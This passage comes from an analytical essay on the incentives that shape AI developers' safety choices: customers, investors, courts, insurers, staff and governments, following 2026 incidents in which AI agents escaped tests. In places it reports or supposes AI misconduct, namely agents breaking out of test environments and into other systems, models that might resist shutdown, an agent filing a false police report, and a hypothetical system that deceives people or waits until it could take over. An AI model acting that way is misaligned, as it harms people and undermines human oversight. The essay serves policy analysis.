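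Anthropic's numbers are firmer because it had to file accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that it earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. But growth slowed sharply, with revenue rising by 45% in the third quarter after rising by roughly 150% in the second. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, its Fable model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. None of these is a reaction to the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Customers can evidently slow a developer's growth within months, but here they seem to have done so because of weaker products.

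| | Before the July incidents | After them | Basis for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, quarterly revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | Press reports |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | $11.6 billion | $16.8 billion | Press reports, consistent with the company's filing |
| OpenAI, valuation | $852 billion (March) | $1.25 trillion (November) | Press reports, without written confirmation from OpenAI |
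| Anthropic, valuation | $965 billion (May) | $1.5 trillion (November) | Price of its public share sale |

Rising revenue rules out a collapse in demand, but it does not show that the incidents cost nothing, because nobody knows what revenue would have been without them. If OpenAI would otherwise have grown by 60%, for example, the break-in cost it almost $700 million in one quarter, and its revenue would still be a record. Researchers would normally compare a company with a similar one that had no incident. But Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents of their own, and a customer who left one of them would probably have gone to another.

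A few large customers could exert more pressure than millions of small ones. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If one of them had demanded better safeguards, Anthropic would have had to take that seriously. But such a customer would mainly care about its own losses, and Tsoy's model shows that a supplier can respond well to those and still ignore the risk of a catastrophe.

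### Investors

Economists often measure the cost of an accident with an event study, which compares a company's share price afterwards with the price expected from movements in the wider market. This method can't measure how investors reacted to the incidents at the two companies most involved, OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither had publicly traded shares in July. Google's parent company and Meta were publicly traded, but their other businesses are so large that ordinary price movements could easily hide the effect of a small loss of confidence in their AI models.

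The occasional valuations in the table are a cruder guide. Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55% between its May fundraising, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and its public share sale in November. OpenAI's valuation reportedly rose by about 47% between March and November, but The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) notes that the company had confirmed only the March figure.

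OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and ended up raising $11 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes the lower target to worries about whether the industry could sustain its spending on infrastructure, and doesn't mention safety.

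Safety concerns may have cost OpenAI more by delaying its stock market listing. Sam Altman said the company had postponed the listing to address them, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic listed first and raised $81 billion, several times what OpenAI raised privately that month. If safety was the reason for the delay, this is probably the largest cost investors have imposed on a developer, though indirectly. But OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait, because it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and investors were nervous.

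Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that a company must publish for investors before it sells shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted 38 pages to risks in its own. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown. It also acknowledged that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and new rules that would hurt its own business (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Nuclear companies feared the same thing after Three Mile Island, which gave them a reason to inspect one another.

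Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are normal in IPO filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a risk, so lawyers prefer to include too much. But The State of AI points out that the same legal duty to disclose risks gives these warnings more weight than those in an interview or a blog post, where talk of existential risk had done Anthropic little harm and helped its image as the careful developer.

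Despite the warnings, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, in a week when an index of large technology companies fell by 4.4%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Investors who hesitated mostly gave commercial reasons. In *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), one fund manager said the valuation was too high because nobody knew how large the market would be or how well Anthropic could defend its position. An analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times worried that misbehaving models might prevent the company from growing.

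Investors have little reason to demand a discount for the risk of extinction. As thezvi notes, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds perform identically. The same is true of shares in a careful developer, a careless one or a company outside AI. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction can't avoid that loss by buying something else, and should therefore choose investments by how they would perform in the other 90% of cases. Share prices can reflect the risk of lawsuits or a ban, but not how much people would pay to avoid extinction.

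Investors also create pressure in the other direction. Companies are likely to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). Frontier developers will need a steady supply of better models to profit from that spending. In its prospectus, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as central to its business and says it may lose to its rivals without such AI. The prospectus gives no figure for spending on safety. Anthropic had separately said that about 6% of the computing power in its AI research went to safety during one week in July, the Hindustan Times reported in *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

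Anthropic's new shareholders can't simply order it to go faster, because its founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale, so it could survive a delay. If it gives in to investors, it will probably be because it needs their money again in a few years or because its staff and founders hold so many shares.

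### Courts

The largest known payment is Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A judge had ruled that the company could train its models on books it had acquired lawfully, but not that it could keep a library of pirated copies. The case did not concern dangerous models, but it shows that courts can make a developer pay heavily for cutting corners to save time.

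The payment also shows how quickly a penalty can shrink relative to a developer's revenue. It equalled about 60% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but 4.5% of revenue in the same months of 2026, or about eight days of sales at that year's third-quarter rate. To take the same share of revenue in 2026, a court would have had to order a payment of about $20 billion.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. More families brought similar claims later that year. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several suits over harm to teenagers, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. They did not disclose the amounts. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT within weeks of the Raine suit, which suggests that a lawsuit can change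 a product before a court rules on it.

Such claims may become more expensive. Internet companies have long relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that mostly protects them from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics doubts that it will protect AI developers as well, because their models help to create the content. Insurers who specialise in AI estimate that the largest developers' potential liabilities already run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. These insurers would benefit if developers believed the estimates, and courts may award less.

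In the most ambitious lawsuit, four nonprofit groups want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported. The groups sued in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 and did not ask for damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and later cases, including an agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

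An order like that would cost developers far more than any settlement so far, but it is hard to obtain. California's unfair competition law lets a private group sue only if it has lost money or property, so the plaintiffs argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. A judge would have to accept this argument and then be willing to halt much of an industry over harm that has mostly not happened yet.

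The plaintiffs rely partly on the developers' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go very badly. They allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If using these warnings as evidence works, executives may talk less about danger. Lawsuits could then make developers more careful but also leave everyone else less aware of the developers' concerns.

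### When the harm exceeds what a company is worth

Liability works best for accidents that a company can pay for. If a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected loss to society is $100 billion. But if the developer is worth $1.4 trillion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $14 billion. A $30 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but the owners would spend at least $16 billion more on it than they could expect to save.

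| Harm, with a 1% chance | Expected loss to society | Most that the owners can expect to lose | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $14 billion | 14% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $14 billion | 1.4% |

Askell and colleagues mentioned this limit in their footnote about bankruptcy. The limit can also make a company prefer the worse of two dangers. Suppose the developer must choose between a design with a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm and one with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion. On average, the first would cost the owners $20 billion and the second at most $14 billion, so they have a financial reason to choose the second, although its expected harm to society is five times as large.

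The limit on what owners can lose rises as developers become more valuable. When OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion to a reported $1.25 trillion, its owners' maximum expected loss from a 1% chance of ruin rose from $8.5 billion to $12.5 billion. This supports the later-correction argument, because richer companies have more to lose. But a valuation is mainly an estimate of future profit, so owners also have more to gain when it rises, and more capable systems can do more harm.

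After a catastrophe, victims would probably recover much less than the developer's owners lost, because the company's market value depends on customers and staff who would leave, and a court can't award that lost value to victims. Executives may lose even less, since they usually don't have to pay their company's debts and may already have sold some shares. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $260 million of shares in the November offering, though each would keep a stake worth more than $18 billion.

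### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that if courts can't make a developer pay after a catastrophe, they should make it pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe. They would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays in addition to compensation for the victims.

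Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case shows that the developer released a system that would harm people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have caused much more harm. Weil wants the developer to pay for that risk as well.

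Suppose the developer worth $1.4 trillion has a system with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm and a 10% chance of causing a near miss instead. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion for society but only $1.4 billion for the owners, who can lose no more than the company is worth, so they ignore the other $8.6 billion. If a court would award $86 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the 10% chance of having to pay would add the missing $8.6 billion. The developer could survive the payment, and it would have to take the whole risk into account before releasing the system.

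Weil also wants courts to hold developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. He wants lawmakers to require developers to carry insurance. Before anything went wrong, a developer would then have to persuade an insurer that its system was safe.

Current American law is an obstacle to such awards. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil accepts that judges or lawmakers would have to change this. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that courts may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. If victims of the near miss suffered $100 million in harm, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $900 million, about 1% of the $86 billion in the example.

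The calculation also depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the correct award would be $8.6 billion. Each side could hire respectable experts to defend the number it preferred. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who briefly advised the White House on AI, has criticised liability law more generally because judges and juries make it case by case, so developers can't know in advance what it requires. In 2025 he proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they accept private certification. That would be more predictable, but it would weaken the threat of damages for large accidents unless the certifiers were very strict.

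Under the proposal, a developer that expected to pay $86 billion if a near miss became known would have as strong a reason to hide it as to prevent it. The plan therefore needs investigators or staff who can expose failures. It would not help with a system that behaved well until it could take over, because there would be no near miss for a court to punish.

The Hugging Face incident was probably the most alarming near miss in AI's history, but nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. A private lawsuit needs a plaintiff who has suffered a loss, and Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying the victim, Hugging Face, for almost $13 billion. Even under Weil's rules, someone would have had to sue.

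### Insurers

Insurers could in principle give AI developers some incentive for safety. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, as the nuclear industry's joint insurer did. Many insurers have instead tried to avoid covering AI risks.

American businesses usually carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many insurers use, has introduced clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, as described in National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

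These exclusions attach a financial cost to the danger, but they don't reward safety. A clause that excludes all generative AI applies equally to the most careful developer's model and the least careful one's. The cost also falls first on the businesses that use AI, which can bear the risk themselves, use less AI, or ask the developer to promise to cover their losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made some promises of this kind without any upper limit, so part of the cost may return to developers through their contracts.

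Developers have trouble buying insurance for themselves. OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks in October 2025 and considered using investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its copyright settlement, and the company told investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident. Its premiums for insuring directors and executives against lawsuits have also been rising.

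Some insurers sell AI policies. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told Hindustan Times that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover isn't available anywhere.

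These newer policies come closer to rewarding safety. Insurers often run simulated tests to estimate how often a model will fail, which amounts to an outside audit. They also ask for evaluation results and records of human oversight, as an insurance lawyer explained in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). An insurer may refuse to pay if the company's answers were false, so the company has a reason to tell the truth about its safeguards.

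For a frontier developer, though, the savings are tiny. If $50 million of cover costs $2.5 million a year and an excellent safety record earns a 40% discount, the developer saves $1 million a year, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Some policies also exclude the hardest cases, such as models whose decisions the customer can't explain, which include every frontier model.

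The market for AI insurance may grow as the market for cyber insurance did. Insurers first excluded cyberattacks and later sold specialised policies for them, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. But insurers learned to price cyberattacks from thousands of separate claims. They would have no earlier claims to help them price a catastrophe caused by AI, which could hit most of an insurer's customers at once if they all used the same model.

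Government help could make insurance easier to get but weaken the incentive for safety. Some people in the industry want the American government to cover losses above a certain amount. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, calls for policies that would make insurance speed up the use of AI. If taxpayers covered the largest losses unconditionally, developers would have even less reason to prevent them. The government could avoid this by making strict safety tests a condition of its support.

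### Staff

Employees know more about a developer's safety than customers, investors or insurers do, and the best of them would be hard to replace. Their July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", showed how many were worried, but it contained no threat of action if their employers carried on. Amodei and other senior leaders could sign it because it required no sacrifice from their companies.

In an earlier 2026 campaign with a more specific demand, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Although the issue was clear and staff at rival companies agreed on it, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI took a contract with the department.

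In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that developers were racing to build self-improving AI without knowing how to control it. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. The Financial Express reported that he gave up shares that had not fully vested. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

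Amodei published his call for a slower pace within about a week of this resignation. The timing suggests that departing staff can influence their employers, but Amodei gave other reasons, and he must have been considering the question for longer than a week. The evidence from 2024 is clearer. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares. That reduced the financial risk of speaking out, but did not slow the development of OpenAI's models. Kokotajlo told Mills that employees of AI companies have since invited him to give talks about safety, and that they keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

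Rising share prices have made it more expensive for employees to resign in protest before they have earned all their shares. An employee with 10,000 shares still to earn would have given up $830,000 by leaving Anthropic at the November offering price. But employees who already own valuable shares can afford to resign once they can sell them. Anthropic's employees also have special voting shares, mostly in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, they can overrule the trust that appoints most of the company's directors.

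Some people who follow the industry expect staff to lose most of their influence as AI takes over research. A threat to resign works only if the company can't easily manage without the person. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 researchers resign. If people do all the research, the company loses about 10% of its research output. If AI systems do 80% of the research and can work without supervision, it loses only about 2%, and could probably make up for that with more computing power.

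The decline may not be steady. As long as AI systems still need people to choose their tasks and check their results, each researcher directs more work than before and becomes harder to replace. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and earned more than $6.6 million for each of them over the previous 12 months. If 100 of the people who direct its AI systems resigned together, the company might lose much more than it would have a few years earlier.

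Critics of the argument also disagree about who had power to begin with. Some think safety researchers never had much, and that companies fund their work mainly to please the people who make models more capable. On this view, staff will keep their influence until AI can replace those people too. Coxon was one of them, having worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Others think all researchers have more influence than they use, because they can also refuse particular tasks, report failures to outsiders or act together with colleagues at rival companies. They can do these things only while they are close enough to the work to see what is going wrong.

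## What governments have imposed, and how rivalry between states affects it

Staff can refuse to help build a dangerous model, but only a government can order a developer and its rivals to stop. In 2023, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law in force specifically for frontier models. President Biden relied on voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them the next year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. However, the order applied mainly to government agencies and is now defunct, according to *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

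General laws did apply to developers. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, under a European privacy law that allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. But no regulator could fine a company for failing to test whether its model might cause a catastrophe.

### From voluntary promises to fines

By December 2026, legislators had passed four main laws that let them do something close to this.

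| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure models against theft | Duties from August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
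| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as New York's, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois penalties, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires the yearly audit. But in 2026 California passed laws, including SB 813, that create a process for approving AI auditors.

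These laws have a wide reach because developers sell the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. Illinois also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). These summaries are useful because the incidents of July 2026 happened during tests, before release.

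The state laws mostly make companies keep promises they write themselves. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework, which no outsider could do before 2026. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to make looser promises. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, although it gave other reasons.

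### How the fines compare with revenue

A fine fixed in dollars becomes less of a threat as a developer grows. In the first nine months of 2025, just before California's governor signed SB 53, Anthropic took more than two and a half hours to earn $1 million. In the third quarter of 2026, it took eight minutes. New York's legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down before signing the act.

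The maximum European fine is 3% of a developer's annual revenue, or about eleven days' income, so it rises as the company grows. For OpenAI, it would be $2.1 billion if revenue were $70 billion a year, which is a high and disputed estimate of its revenue rate. However, the law uses revenue from the preceding financial year, which can be much lower for a fast-growing company. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue was $75 million for the first nine months of 2025 and almost $1 billion for the same months of 2026. The 2026 revenue will count only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, reaches its decision in 2027.

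Even the full $2.1 billion fine would not change the earlier decision rule much. Suppose today's developer, which gains $20 billion from speed, sees a 50% chance of that fine if it rushes. Its net gain from rushing falls to about $19 billion, so waiting becomes worthwhile if it cuts risk by 1.9 percentage points instead of 2.

The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which is a stronger measure than a fine. If a developer with $70 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in Europe (a hypothetical share), a two-month ban would cost it about $2.3 billion, more than the maximum fine.

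### What governments have enforced

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to impose fines only weeks after the July incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office sent both companies formal requests in October for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was studying the companies' replies.

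It isn't clear that the Commission would win. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act has exemptions for research, and some experts think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If courts accept this reading, developers will have a reason to build stronger test environments. Otherwise, the act will not cover the stage at which the most alarming failures so far took place.

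In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable for harm when a cybersecurity test they set up leads to a hack, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the FTC planned to question the companies' top executives, and that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

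The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking a privacy order it had accepted in 2012. FTC enforcement might therefore do more to deter OpenAI or Anthropic from a second offence than from a first.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September, and Australia held a hearing. Such inquiries can force companies to release documents and can embarrass executives, but they can't impose fines.

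By early December, no government had announced a fine for the July incidents. Fines may still follow, since only five months had passed and the Facebook investigation took 16. But both companies released new models while officials were collecting documents. Illinois's audits will start in January 2028, 18 months after the governor signed the law and well after the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning of an internet takeover.

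### The White House Accord

The American government changed its position twice in 2026. President Trump had favoured as few rules as possible, but in June he ordered a voluntary system in which the government could examine frontier models before release, apparently because of new models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). The order fits the later-correction argument, since a visible danger made a reluctant government more careful. But in September, as the danger became even more visible, Trump chose what he called "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

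On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories, who included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
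- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Gan notes that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't set up a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who wants more work from the company has a reason to be lenient. The accord resembles the promises Biden collected in 2023, when models were much weaker, and the voluntary programme that failed to restrain American investment banks before 2008.

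Supporters of the accord can answer that it commits companies such as xAI and Meta, which had promised little when Amodei called for a slower pace. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Legislators would find this easier if the companies had already hired auditors and agreed on standards.

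The companies have at least accepted deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their board committees should also have met by that January date. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, whereas INPO's inspectors were backed by the NRC.

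### Why a government may prefer speed

When the heads of the leading developers called for a slower pace in September, Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*). In November he told a summit in China that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

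A president has economic reasons to take this view. Spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, and AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. If a government slowed the industry, voters could feel the effect on jobs and pensions within months, but they would never see the catastrophe the slowdown might have prevented. A president who leaves office in January 2029 can also reasonably expect a successor to face most of the danger. Governments therefore face the same kind of externality as companies.

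The same officials often have to both promote the AI industry and police it. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead, and gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Ferguson, whose FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, is one of its four leaders.

Voters have started to push the other way. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some of these voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than safety. Still, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, and a business group has proposed letting the government halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

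Trump can veto any such law. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need votes from about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override the veto.

Governments that host no leading developer have less to lose from strict rules. Illinois requires audits, unlike SB 53 in California, where most of the industry is based, and the EU has the largest fines. These are only a few cases, and strict rules carry risks for such governments too. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a fine for OpenAI could lead to retaliation against European exporters in unrelated industries.

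### Lobbying for and against rules

Developers have supported some rules and opposed others. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments, and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it, then signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

Both sides now also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million, campaigned against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Its backers include Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later called for limits on how capable AI may become. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, so the fund's backers are presumably more worried about future laws than about current fines. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules.

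Much of the industry wants Congress to replace state AI laws with one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The association's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state rules burden small companies most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

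### Attempts to override state law

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The administration then tried to restrict state laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

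This pressure has worked in some states. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois have survived, and Utah's bill may return. Its author, Doug Fiefia, won the Republican primary for a state Senate seat with 69.5% of the vote four months after the White House opposed the bill.

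The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote it, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stand. Her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

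Even failed attempts to override state law can weaken it. Suppose a developer would face a $3 million fine for breaking a state law, but thinks there is a 40% chance that a court or Congress will cancel the law first. Its expected fine is then at most $1.8 million, and it may put off hiring the staff it would need to comply.

### Talks between the United States and China

The argument that slowing down would let China win assumes that China would not slow down too. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for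 testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). No written statement from the talks included the military agreement, so neither side can easily hold the other to it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that fatal mistakes by military AI would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider."

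A channel for warnings could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI or let either one check what the other's developers are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals who can't detect secret racing may be unable to sustain a slower pace even when both want it.

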